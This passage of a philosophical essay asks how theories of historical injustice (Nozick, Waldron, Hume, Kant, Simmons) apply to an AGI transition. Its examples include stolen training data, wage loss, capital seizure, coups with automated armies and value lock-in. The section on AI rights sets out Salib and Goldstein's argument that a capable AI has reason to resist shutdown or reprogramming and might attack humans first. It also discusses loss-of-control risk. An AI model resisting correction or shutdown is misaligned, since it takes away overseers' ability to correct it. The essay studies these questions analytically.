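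Many writers get nothing from the settlement. Some of the seven million copies were duplicates, but the settlement also excludes books that nobody registered promptly with the US Copyright Office. The Authors Guild warns that someone with a short story in an anthology will probably receive no share, even if she earns royalties from it. If copying her story was wrong, it was just as wrong as copying a registered novel, and the settlement includes no moral reason for treating her differently.

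### Wages lost to AI

Suppose that Marta earns £40,000 a year translating contracts, until her clients switch to an AI system that costs them £400. She loses nearly all her income, but it is hard to say what anyone has taken from her. She still has her skills and possessions, and her clients never owed her next year's work. On Nozick's principles, they may spend their money elsewhere, just as Wilt Chamberlain's fans may stay at home next season. Under an end-state principle, the distribution may well be unjust if she is poor in a rich country, but it probably isn't if she has a good income from another source.

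Marta's loss could still result from a taking. A client might have broken a contract that guaranteed her ten years of work, or the developer might have trained the system on translations it stole from her. In the second case, it would be hard to show that the theft caused her loss, because removing any one translator's work from the training data would probably leave the system just as good. Treating the translators as a group would help, since the system might not exist without their combined work. But someone would then have to divide the compensation among thousands of people whose contributions nobody can separate.

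### Taxing capital and seizing it

If wages collapse, a government might support people with the income from capital, such as machines, buildings and shares in companies. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control over capital they would give ordinary people.

| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
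| Philanthropy | gifts from the owners of the robots | none |
| Universal basic income | cash from the government | only their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | dividends from capital the state owns | the state acts for them as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | their own shares | they vote as shareholders themselves |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | their own machines or buildings | they can direct them or shut them down |

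Trammell and Ho leave aside how the state would raise the money, which is the main question under a historical principle. Suppose a government wants every citizen to own part of the AI industry. It could tax all company profits for twenty years and buy shares at the market price, or it could decree that the shares of five founders now belong to the public. Citizens might end up with identical shares either way, so under an end-state principle the tax would be better only if the decree had worse effects, such as frightening investors. Nozick would condemn both, because he held that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour and would allow a levy on the founders only if it rectified some earlier injustice.

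Most people think that a tax can be legitimate when a seizure isn't, and neither principle easily explains why. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that the law, including tax law, determines what people own, so nobody has a prior claim to all of their pre-tax income. On this view, a general tax that parliament announces in advance takes nothing the founders already owned, while the decree breaks the rules under which they held their shares. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because a 100 per cent tax that applied only to the five founders would effectively be a seizure.

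The poor could also become victims of expropriation, depending on whether a country supports them through a basic income or through shares of their own. Suppose a later government cuts off ten million people whose support it no longer needs. If they were living on a basic income, the government would only be stopping a payment, and on Nozick's principles they never owned next year's payment. If they owned shares they had justly acquired, the government would have to confiscate those shares. Both acts would be unjust under an end-state principle because they leave people destitute, but only confiscation would give them a claim to get particular things back.

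Trammell and Ho discuss the fear that people who live on transfers could lose them, since they may not have the bargaining power of workers who can strike. They also point out that rich countries already support many old and disabled people whose labour has little market value, so transfers needn't stop just because people no longer work.

### Taking power

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could concentrate almost all power in one country, one company or even one person. Automated armies add to the danger because human soldiers sometimes refuse to take part in a coup. The victims would include everybody who lost a say in how they are governed. Nozick's theory condemns the use of force. An end-state principle that covers only income might not rule out a generous dictatorship, so anyone who objects to one on end-state grounds has to count political power among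 the things people should share.

A group could also come to dominate the world without wronging anyone. Suppose a country's output is 100 divided by the number of years left until some future date, so its growth keeps accelerating, and a rival follows the same path one year behind. With ten years left, the leader produces 10 and the rival about 9. With one year left, the leader produces 100 and the rival 50. The leader has gone from producing about a tenth more than its rival to producing twice as much, although neither side has cheated. If both economies had grown at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs would not have changed.

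The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding group of people who mainly want to make paperclips. They work hard, deal honestly and make everyone else richer, and after some decades they control most of the economy. They never harm anybody, but most of the resources of the future will go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from a catastrophe in which they killed people and took their property. Nozick would have to say that the group committed no injustice, since the scenario is his Chamberlain example on a larger scale. Someone who wants power to be widely shared will object to the result, but will struggle to name anyone who owes redress for it.

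### A few people acting for everyone

A group might instead use force because it believes that otherwise everyone will die. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has defended something like this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless something changes, people will probably build AGI that they can't control, and it will destroy humanity.
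2. Ideally a competent worldwide collaboration would prevent this, but none exists.
3. So the task falls to whoever is in a position to do it, even if that is a small group.
4. The group should end the immediate danger and then leave the shape of the future to a process that lets people's moral views keep developing.

Soares thinks it would be a tragedy for any group to lock the future into its present values, as it would have been if the Romans had done so with theirs. He accepts that the situation involves an enormous moral hazard, but doesn't think this is a reason to do nothing, because doing nothing wouldn't leave humanity free to choose either.

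If the first step is true, the argument is hard to dismiss. Carlsmith distinguishes defending oneself against an aggressor, competing with people who want different things, and becoming an aggressor. Soares could say that someone who recklessly builds a deadly machine is already a threat to everyone, so stopping them is defence. This would justify necessary and proportionate force against that person, but it wouldn't obviously justify coercing a careful rival or ruling bystanders afterwards.

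Nozick thought people could forbid an activity that was too dangerous to others, but had to compensate anyone the ban put at a disadvantage. For instance, if they forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, they must make up for the cost of getting around by other means. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on a stranger. In a general shutdown of AI, a developer who knew the danger would seem to be owed nothing, like the man with the revolver, while a hospital that had been using AI safely would seem closer to the driver and so be owed compensation.

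A more serious objection is that the group would decide for itself whether society had failed. Christie's worry about governments that judge their own title to land applies here too, and the stakes are higher. And no one could enforce the group's promise to give up power. Soares expects people who can build AGI safely to understand the moral hazard, and says that the serious researchers he knows want to avoid imposing their values. But the first group to gain the power might be an army or a company with other aims, and even sincere people may find reasons to postpone a handover.

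If the danger was real and the group succeeded, the people it coerced would be alive because of its actions. The group might owe them no reparation on Harrison's account, since it left them better off, but on Lambrecht's account they could still complain that it had wronged them.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

The developers who create such a danger may also wrong people, even if no disaster follows. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots, and released them while predicting that AI might take everyone's job and even destroy the world. This complaint is much stronger about the risk than about the product. Companies rarely ask the public before selling something, and people can decline to use a chatbot, but nobody can opt out of a disaster that kills everyone. *AI Rights for Human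 Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, cites a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers put the chance of humans losing control of AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad, at about 19 per cent.

Current polls make it hard to argue that Americans have tacitly agreed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent favoured slowing down. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll that found wide support for keeping AI under human control. In the same poll, 64 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, according to Fortune's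 *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In a survey of 1,000 registered voters reported in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), 58 per cent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything.

These polls, however, cover only one of the many countries that would share the risk, and answering a poll isn't the same as voting. Requiring unanimous consent would also be too strict, because cars and aeroplanes put strangers in some danger, and nobody could travel if every stranger had a veto. Nozick therefore considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they paid for any resulting harm. That can't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or be compensated. Under an end-state principle, whether taking the risk was just would depend on how large it was compared with the benefits,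 such as new medicines, and on who was likely to enjoy them.

If the gamble succeeds, people will have run a terrible risk and come to no harm, but they may still have a claim to more than an apology. Suppose a trustee secretly bets a family's savings on a horse and wins. The family has lost nothing, yet it is legally entitled to the winnings because the trustee bet its money. People whose lives a company has staked could make a similar argument for a share of the profits. The comparison is imperfect, since the winnings came partly from the company's own money and work. Still, it gives people a reason to claim part of the gains from AGI even if they never lost a job to it or had a book taken to train it.

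### First claims in space

Some of those gains could come from outer space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever leads in technology might turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, but a 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract there.

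In 1974, Nozick asked whether a private astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars has mixed his labour with that plot, with the planet or with the whole uninhabited universe. He didn't answer, but his version of the Lockean proviso would let the astronaut keep only what leaves nobody else worse off. If one company's machines reached every useful asteroid first, the proviso would allow the company to claim the asteroids, because nobody was living off them. It would forbid the company from building so many solar collectors around the sun that crops failed on Earth.

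On Nozick's view, a single company could own nearly everything in the solar system. Latecomers would have a better case on Simmons's view, since the company could keep only a fair share. An egalitarian would object simply because one owner had so much. Even on Nozick's view, the company's claim might be in doubt if it had bought its rockets with profits from the valley. The asteroids belonged to nobody, but his clauses don't cover the ownership of things acquired with stolen means.

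Carlsmith doubts that humans have any special claim to distant galaxies, since competing for them is more like racing to settle empty land than defending a country from invasion. The comparison needs some care, since colonial governments often described land as empty when people were living on it.

### AI systems as victims

The AI systems that reach the asteroids could be victims themselves if they have moral standing, meaning that how people treat them matters for their own sake. Nobody knows how to tell whether they do. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) describes a dilemma posed by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. If people give full moral status to systems that aren't conscious, they will waste enormous resources and may paralyse useful technology, but denying it to conscious systems may mean exploiting sentient beings on a vast scale. *Principles for Responsible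 AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends that organisations develop conscious AI only under strict conditions, and that they generally pause and not deploy a system if they discover they have made it conscious by accident.

A company could take an AI's labour, delete it, or retrain it to want something else. If the AI is a person, Nozick's theory seems to forbid all of these, because persons own themselves. The company can't reply that it owns whatever it makes, because, as Nozick saw, that argument would also let parents own their children. Under an end-state principle that counts the AI's welfare, justice would depend on how well the AI's life goes, so keeping it as a contented servant might not be unjust.

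Suppose a company builds a robot with human-like feelings that enjoys nothing except cleaning and looks forward to deletion when a better model comes out. It agrees to everything its owner asks. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that designing such a being would be wrong, because an AI that deserves the same moral consideration as a human should be able to appreciate its own worth. A defender of the company could answer that the robot would never have existed with any other design, so the design hasn't made it worse off. The same argument threatened Nadia's claim, and Lambrecht's reply, that a wrong needn't leave anyone worse off, can be made here too. The defender could add that humans don't choose their basic desires either, but nobody gave humans those desires in order to profit from their obedience.

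Carlsmith is more concerned with AI systems that want different things from humans. He thinks people should treat such systems as they would want a more powerful species to treat them. People shouldn't kill, enslave or oppress these systems, and should help them when that takes little sacrifice. If AI systems with moral standing are already living alongside humans, he thinks they should plausibly have some influence over the future they share. This tolerance wouldn't protect an AI that wanted to murder people or torture others on its own property, but he is open to extending it even to systems that aren't sentient. If he is right, routine safety work could sometimes wrong an AI, since engineers often retrain a system because it wants the wrong things, and they could plead self-defence only if the system was dangerous rather than merely odd.

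Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights on the grounds of human safety. The law now treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them, and a company has strong reason to shut down or reprogram a system whose goals diverge from its own. A capable AI therefore has a reason to resist. Suppose that peace between humans and the AI is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3.

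Salib and Goldstein argue that if AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damage, humans and AIs could trade, which would make peace far more valuable. Suppose trade raises the value of peace in the example to 8, while a surprise attack still brings 4. A side that expects peace will now keep it, but a side that expects an attack will still attack first, so the rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans may have something to sell for longer than many expect, because even an AI that was better at everything might find some tasks not worth its time.

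Their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI can suffer or has moral standing, so these rights wouldn't settle what wrong a government would commit if it later confiscated an AI's savings. Companies also legally own property, and a government that seizes a company's assets wrongs the shareholders. An AI that owned its savings would have no shareholders, so unless the AI had moral standing, confiscating its savings might wrong nobody, even if the confiscation gave other AI systems a reason to stop trusting humans.

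## Would those injustices be superseded in a just world after AGI?

Many of the wrongs that might happen on the way to AGI would take only a few years, and the world after them could be much richer and fairer than the present one. Suppose that by year fifty in the valley, medicine has also improved so much that people rarely die of old age. On Waldron's thesis, whether the seizure still leaves an injustice depends on which circumstances have changed, and AGI would change nearly all of those he discusses.

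No published work seems to apply the thesis to AGI. Truccone-Borgogno's work on the carbon budget may come closest, since it also concerns people who don't exist yet. Any verdict on AGI must therefore be inferred from Waldron's conditions and from what economists and philosophers have written about wealth and power after AGI.

### When nobody goes short

F may stay at G's waterhole because its members would otherwise die of thirst. If someone gave F a machine that drew 10,000 litres of water a day from the air, F would no longer need the waterhole, and G could have it back if supersession had only made G's claim dormant. AGI could similarly provide most necessities. Returning the valley's land might cause deaths in year ten, when hospitals run on its power, but by year fifty, when robots can build new power stations in a desert within a month, returning it might not deprive anyone of anything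 they need.

Abundance therefore seems to weaken Waldron's best argument for supersession. Thirst mattered at the waterhole because it gave F a claim that could compete with G's, and in a world of plenty the company that runs the data centres has no such claim. A minister could object that the farmers' grandchildren need nothing, and Waldron does describe a superseded situation as one that is no longer unjust relative to present needs, claims and deserts, but the farmers' title never depended on their being poor.

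If need supersedes any claims during an AI transition, it may do so only for a few years in the middle, when people already depend on the machines but can't yet replace them. A government that declared the claims permanently superseded in year ten would be acting too soon.

The country might also be rich without sharing its wealth. If ten million people were still hungry in year fifty, they would have a claim on the country's whole output, but their hunger wouldn't be a reason to let this company keep this valley.

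### What robots can't make more of

In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas suggested that work people value partly because a human does it (the "relational sector") would stay scarce after AGI. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander adds land on Earth and authentic old objects. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, imagines extremely rich people bidding for the world's most beautiful beach while ignoring ordinary houses around Kansas City. Political power is scarce in a stricter sense, because one person's share of control over a government can rise only if somebody else's falls.

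This kind of scarcity could reduce the farmers' claim, though it doesn't bring back the argument from thirst, because nobody needs a beach to survive. Suppose the valley becomes the best industrial site on the continent, worth £4 trillion. Returning it would give each of forty thousand people £100 million, in a country where the average person has £2 million. On Simmons's view, they could keep only a fair share. The surplus should go to the public rather than the company, because whatever makes £100 million too much for a farmer also makes £4 trillion too much for the company.

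Outer space is the extreme case. *How to make the future better* suggests that the solar system could supply a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) suggests that other star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. Giving resources in space to whoever claimed them first would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and auctioning them would favour the richest.

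Alexander counts 400 billion stars in the galaxy and 3,000 billionaires on Earth. Dividing the stars equally among the eight billion people alive today would give each person fifty, while dividing them among the billionaires alone would give each about 133 million. No billionaire could justify owning that many stars by need. People left with nothing could object on grounds of equality without proving that anyone had robbed them.

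Redress might also have to come before the auction. If a thief steals someone's savings and returns them a year after the last star is sold, the victim has still lost her only chance to bid.

### People who don't die

Garner's "temporality problem" is that the people who committed a historic wrong and the people who suffered it are both gone. Very long lives would remove this problem. Rosa, who was ten when the soldiers drove her out, could still press her own claim at six hundred, perhaps against the minister who gave the order. Under Lambrecht's definition, the seizure might never become a historic injustice, because the definition requires the wrongdoers and victims to be dead.

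Long lives would also weaken the argument about F's children. If the adult invaders never die, their children never inherit what the invaders took, and the victims can ask for it back from the invaders themselves rather than from innocent heirs.

The minister might reply that after six centuries he is hardly the same person. Derek Parfit similarly suggested that a man of ninety may not deserve punishment for a crime he committed at twenty. But returning a stolen valley isn't a punishment, and a man who expects his bank to honour a deposit from six centuries ago can't easily disown an obligation of the same age. If the passage of time weakened his obligation, it would also weaken Rosa's claim to her own savings.

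People would still have children. Alexander imagines a future with eight billion people from before AGI and 92 billion born later, and thinks artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a rich person have thousands or millions of children. A minister who raised a million children in the valley would be deliberately recreating Waldron's third waterhole scenario. In a rich country this seems fairly easy to resolve, because the public could house the children elsewhere, or let them stay, without leaving the minister in charge of the land.

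Attachment would probably count for less too, at least at first. Lambrecht reads Waldron as requiring people to have lived on the land for generations, but an AI transition might take ten years. Hardly anyone would grow up in a data centre run by machines, and its shareholders might own it through a fund without knowing where it is.

But people might learn to create attachments deliberately. Forethought expects most beings after AGI to be AI systems with preferences that someone has chosen, and expects people to be able to alter their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A company could fill the valley with AI residents who loved it from their first day, and Rosa could make sure that her own love of it never faded. If Waldron is right that an attachment can count even when someone has deliberately kept it alive, and if deliberately created attachments count too, the valley might belong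 to whoever was better at engineering attachments to it.

More plausibly, nobody can strengthen their own claim to land by creating beings who want it. The residents might still be owed consideration for their own sake, as F's children are, and the company should have to find them somewhere good to live.

### Better records and harder estimates

Waldron lists the loss of evidence about the original title among the usual effects of time. An AI transition may leave better evidence than any earlier upheaval, because satellite images, payment records and messages will document it as it happens, and AI can search them all. A court fifty years later might know exactly which family farmed each field and which officer signed each order.

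It might still have no idea what the families would have had without the seizure. If the valley's data centres brought AGI forward by a year, the world economy would have followed a different path without them. Growth that keeps accelerating can turn a one-year lead into a very large one, so even which country became dominant might depend on the valley. This is harder to work out than it was for Ellen's lost farm.

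Forethought expects advanced AI to forecast far better than people can now. Better forecasting might settle what crops would have sold for, but it doesn't answer Waldron's objection that there is no fact about what people would freely have chosen. If the victim were a digital person, investigators could perhaps restart a copy saved before the theft and watch what it chose. But they would learn only what the copy did, and they would have created somebody to obtain evidence.

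### One per cent of what?

Lena owns 1 unit of wealth in an economy of 100 units, and a thief takes it. Fifty years later, AGI has raised the economy to 10,000 units. If prices haven't changed, giving her back 1 unit lets her buy what she could have bought before. But that unit is now 0.01 per cent of the economy, and restoring her original 1 per cent would cost 100 units.

The theories differ widely on what she should get. For the last two rows of the table, suppose that the country has always had a thousand people and that basic needs cost 0.5 per person.

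| Basis for paying Lena | Amount |
|---|---|
| Return of the sum the thief took | 1 |
| That sum with 3 per cent compound interest | 4.4 |
| Nozick's estimate of what she would have had | 56 |
| Return of a 1 per cent stake in every company | 100 |
| An equal share for everyone | 10 |
| Enough for basic needs | 0.5 |

In Waldron's later account of compensation, unpaid damages grow like a debt, which supports the second row. He doesn't fix an interest rate, but at about 9.6 per cent, the rate at which this economy grew, the interest would bring her up to 100.

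For Nozick's estimate, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Lena would have kept everything invested and ended with 100, a 30 per cent chance that she would have spent most of the gains and ended with 20, and a 20 per cent chance that she would have spent it all. Her expected holding is then 56. But if the thief took shares, and nobody has diluted them since, she still owns those shares under Nozick's clauses. Returning them gives her 100, and nobody has to guess how she would have invested. So which theory supports the largest payment depends on whether Lena's money was invested or held as cash when it was stolen.

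Egalitarians would give her 10 even if nobody had robbed her. The theft matters to them only if it is the reason she now has less than 10.

Sher's objection that large claims pay people for work they never did is much weaker here. After AGI, Lena's investments would have grown without any work from her, and the thief did no work either. If he invested what he took, he now has 100. If he only has to pay back the 1 he stole, he keeps 99, as though Lena had given him an interest-free loan.

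The case for restoring her share is therefore strongest against a thief who still has the proceeds. It is weaker when taxpayers have to pay, although paying 100 out of 10,000 would burden the country no more than paying 1 out of 100 would have on the day of the theft.

The gap could open very quickly. Alexander supposes, as a deliberately wild figure, that investments might grow a thousandfold in one year early on. Someone robbed of $25,000 at the start of that year would be $25 million poorer by the end.

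### Fortunes that stop fading

A claim to 1 per cent of everything assumes that Lena's share would have lasted, and few fortunes have lasted in the past. Christiano writes in *Machine intelligence and capital* that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the present, but he thinks there is a good chance that the distribution soon after human-level AI will have very long-lasting effects.

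Trammell gives an economic reason. So far, each extra machine that rich people build has been worth less than the last, because there are only so many workers to use the machines. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. The shortage of workers also pushes up wages, so part of the benefit goes to people who own no machines. Once robots can do the workers' jobs, extra machines stay useful, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines.

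The 2024 essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warned that AI could entrench people who are already powerful and reduce society's incentive to care about everyone else. In Alexander's summary, nobody will be able to rise by working or starting a business, and equally good AI advisers will earn everyone the same return, so each person's share of the world's wealth will stay roughly where it was when AGI arrived.

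Trammell thinks shares could become even more unequal. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is now 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell thinks the figure for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and returns. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich tend to save more, and they can invest in private companies that aren't open to small investors. If one fortune starts ten times as large as another and grows at 9 per cent a year while the other grows at 8 per cent, it will be about 63 times as large after two centuries.

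If this is right, an unjust fortune wouldn't fade as fortunes often have. The American slaveholders' grandsons recovered partly through marriage and family connections, but after full automation a family that lost its capital might have no way to recover. The victims' descendants, or the victims themselves if they lived long enough, would remain worse off because of the theft. It is hard to see what change in circumstances would end their claim.

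But there are good reasons to doubt that shares will freeze. Alexander thinks it quite likely that voters who tolerate great wealth today would tax it once its owners had become "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Suppose a country takes 2 per cent of all wealth each year and divides the proceeds equally, while everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return. The gap between any fortune and the average, as a proportion of the average, then shrinks by 2 per cent a year and halves in about 34 years.

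If this tax had been in place from the start, Lena would have 42.8 after fifty years without the theft and 6.4 with it, even though the thief took everything. That difference of 36.4 would shrink to less than a fifth of an average person's wealth after two hundred years. Hardly any of her claim to a share would be left, without the tax office ever investigating where anyone's money came from. This is probably the most likely way for claims to property to fade after AGI, but it depends on somebody adopting the tax.

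Some people doubt that today's property rights will survive. *On owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to expect that shares in OpenAI will soon buy galaxies. A reader's reply suggests that AI systems may keep obeying the law and their owners, as a good remote worker would. If property rights did disappear for everyone, neither Lena nor the thief would have a right to the stolen shares. But if the new order replaced property with ranks and gave the high ranks to people who had been rich, the theft would still determine who had what.

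### Rulers who stay

Taxing unjust fortunes requires a government willing to do it, and the people who took the fortunes may also control the government. In the past such people eventually died, and their successors often wanted something else. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values or goals far into the future.

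Forethought describes how a dominant power might do this. The power would train an AGI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution, put police and military robots under the AGI's control, and store copies of it in many places. The original AGI could be reloaded to inspect later versions for drift. It could also settle disputes about the constitution, as Madison and Hamilton could for the American constitution if they were still alive.

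Rulers wouldn't need all this at the start. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A ruler might also stay alive, or copy himself so that every general and minister had his mind. He might not need to frighten his subjects, because he could have them designed to approve of him.

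Suppose a council seized power during the transition with an automated army. Fifty years later, it governs well. People are rich, healthy and free to say what they like, but the council can veto any law, and no vote can remove it. Has its seizure of power been superseded?

A family that has lived on stolen land for fifty years would lose its home if the owners returned, but nobody needs the council's veto to live, unless removing it would cause a war. In that case, the council may have a reason to keep the veto until the danger has passed. But it also has a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger, and after fifty years with an army that never disobeys, it can hardly claim it lacked time to prepare a safe handover.

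More fundamentally, each use of the veto denies people a say today, and even someone who had never heard of the coup could object to that. So the council is doing more than keeping the proceeds of an old wrong, and changed circumstances can't justify its veto unless they give it a right to rule now. Waldron's argument about sovereignty, which appeals to the services modern states provide and everyone relies on, doesn't establish that right, because machines would provide those services and could do so just as well under an elected government.

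The council could gain a better claim to rule by standing for election and accepting the result. If it won fairly, it would govern by the voters' choice rather than by conquest. But the election would mean little if the council had designed the voters to support it. A promise made at gunpoint isn't binding, and manufactured consent seems no better, even though the voters feel no fear.

An entrenched order isn't always unjust. Forethought gives the American founders as an example of people whose values have lasted, in a modified form, for over 250 years. Their constitution protected slavery, and later generations ended slavery by amending it. An AGI that faithfully enforced the constitution, including the rules for changing it, would have allowed this, but one that enforced the founders' own opinions might not have. The justice of an entrenched order therefore seems to depend on whether the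 people who live under it can change it, and whether those it wronged can still make their case. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can still guide itself towards the best outcomes, with many moral views and possible futures open to it. The council might keep people very comfortable without allowing anything like that.

Hume's theory, on which a settled balance of force can determine what counts as just, would be more favourable to the council. But Hume thought that people would owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist them or make their resentment felt. After AGI, most humans might be in that position, with no labour to withhold and no army that could win. Trammell and Ho consider giving citizens the power to switch off some of the machines partly for this reason. Because people can lose their claims to justice under Hume's theory by becoming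 too weak, it is a poor guide to what those in power may keep.

The council might not last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. His argument is a reason not to call any lock-in permanent, but competition so distant would be little comfort to people living under the council.

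### Four kinds of wrong

Claims to *taken property* would probably lapse in part. Someone who moved into a house in good faith has a reason to stay, even in a world of plenty, because another house wouldn't be the same home. Loewe would give such a person's expectations considerable weight. A company's shares in a data centre are easier to return, and a wrongdoer who is still alive has no good reason to keep them. If the country has taxed wealth heavily for centuries, there may be little left to return, but if the distribution of wealth has frozen, the claim could last as long as the fortune does.

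*Seized authority* seems much harder to supersede while the people who seized it, or the machines they built to enforce their wishes, remain in control. Paying people doesn't give them back a say. But once people have an equal say again, the old constitution need not be restored in every detail. When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Soviet Union in 1991, they claimed to be restoring a sovereignty that it had unlawfully interrupted in 1940 and 1941. Waldron cites a legal scholar who notes that other states' attitudes to this claim varied sharply. But even people who accepted it could see that the population had changed over half a century, and that the restored states would have to treat all their residents justly.

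*Killing* someone gives the killer nothing that changed circumstances could make it just for him to keep. Waldron thinks that people who carry out ethnic cleansing should stand trial for crimes against humanity, and a killer who lives for centuries could still be tried. The victim's loss may also be much greater than it looked at the time. A man of forty shot by soldiers in the valley seemed to lose about forty years, but if treatments that stop ageing arrived ten years later, he lost centuries.

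The more people the soldiers killed, the fewer are left to claim the victims' land, so the supersession thesis might let newcomers keep homes that the killings emptied. But the killers needn't benefit, because the lack of a surviving owner doesn't give them good title to the land. The state could take it from them and use it for everyone.

*Unpaid work by AI systems* is the most uncertain case, because it may not have wronged anyone. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reason for treating something other than a human as a legal person. Instrumental reasons, such as making somebody accountable, explain why companies are legal persons, while inherent reasons appeal to moral worth and autonomy. Chesterman concludes that neither is yet enough to justify personhood for AI. The distinction would matter to a claim for back pay. A government that gave AI systems the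 right to own property because they had moral standing all along would have a reason to pay them for earlier work, but one that did so only to encourage trade and peace, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would have no obvious reason to.

The amount owed to AI systems depends heavily on how their work is valued. If they do nearly all the work in an economy with an output of 10,000, a theory that gives workers what they produce might award them nearly all of that output. But companies can copy an AI cheaply, so competition would push its market wage down towards the cost of running it, which its owner has already paid. If compensation were based on that wage, the systems might be owed almost nothing.

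If the larger claim were right, the argument from thirst might apply again after AGI. Humans who could no longer earn a living would depend on what the AI systems owned, as F depended on G's waterhole, and the systems would have to share. But need would entitle humans only to enough to live decently, perhaps a small part of the 10,000. It wouldn't entitle them to keep owning the systems, just as the drought entitled F to drink G's water but not to enslave G.

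Some AI victims could also be brought back, unlike human victims who have died. If a company had deleted a system but kept its file, it could start the system again. The company would then have to work out whether it owed the back pay to that system alone or to each of the thousands of copies that had done the work.

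## Can an unjust origin make a just future less good?

Suppose the country eventually settles every claim over the valley. Rosa accepts a sum she was free to refuse, the ministers give up what they gained, and the government publicly admits what the soldiers did. By year sixty, nobody owes anybody anything. The country is as rich, fair and happy as the other country, whose government bought the valley at a price the farmers were glad to take.

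A visitor who knew both histories might still think less of the first country. She might doubt that a government with such a past has any right to rule. Or she might accept its right to rule, but think the country's history is worth less than its neighbour's, even though its present is just as good.

### Governments that began by force

Hume observed in *Of the Original Contract* that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. If a violent beginning ruled out a right to govern, hardly any government would have that right.

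Hume was arguing against the theory that governments get their authority from an agreement with their subjects. In his view, people obey a conqueror at first out of fear, and over time come to regard his family as their lawful rulers. They consent because they think long possession has already given their ruler a title. Hume also denied that people agree to be ruled just by staying where they are. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

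Hume thinks people should obey their government because society couldn't survive without one, which is true however the government began. Similarly, he thinks every title to land or houses rests on fraud or injustice if traced back far enough, and that people couldn't live together if everyone investigated titles this closely. This is a reason not to investigate old injustices when doing so would cause disorder. It doesn't make an unjust origin just, and it has little force in a country that has already investigated its past and made amends peacefully.

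Even for Hume, how a government came to power still matters long afterwards. He notes that the House of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years, while support for its rivals seemed to grow daily. He also says that people blame supporters of the exiled Stuart kings because they think the country was right to expel the Stuarts, not merely because those supporters have stayed loyal for so long.

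In *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, Kant told subjects not to reason "too curiously" about the origin of the supreme power, as though that origin put their duty to obey in doubt. He thought a people could judge with legal authority only when already united under a common legislature, so they had no independent authority to judge that legislature. Even after an unlawful revolution, subjects must obey the new constitution as good citizens. But a deposed monarch who seeks to return keeps his rights, because the rebellion against him was unjust. On this view, a government can bind everyone who lives under it while somebody still has a claim arising from how it began.

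Kant may not help the visitor much, because he forbids resistance even to unbearable abuse. His argument would rule out resistance to a council with an automated army as firmly as resistance to an elected parliament. He expected rulers to remove unjust institutions gradually, for instance by leaving hereditary positions unfilled as they fell vacant, but that wouldn't work if the nobles who held them never died.

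### A good state and a right to rule

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. To *justify* a state is to show that a state of its kind is morally acceptable and better than having no state. A *legitimate* state has the exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to demand that they comply, and to force them to if they don't.

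Simmons compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be honest, efficient and generous, but it can't enrol a stranger and send her the bill. On the view he defends, which comes from Locke, a state also needs the right sort of dealings with a person before it can legitimately rule her, above all her free and informed consent. It might therefore be legitimate over one woman and not over her neighbour. Loyalty isn't enough, because a state could produce it by indoctrination. A state imposed by force could protect everybody well and still lack legitimacy.

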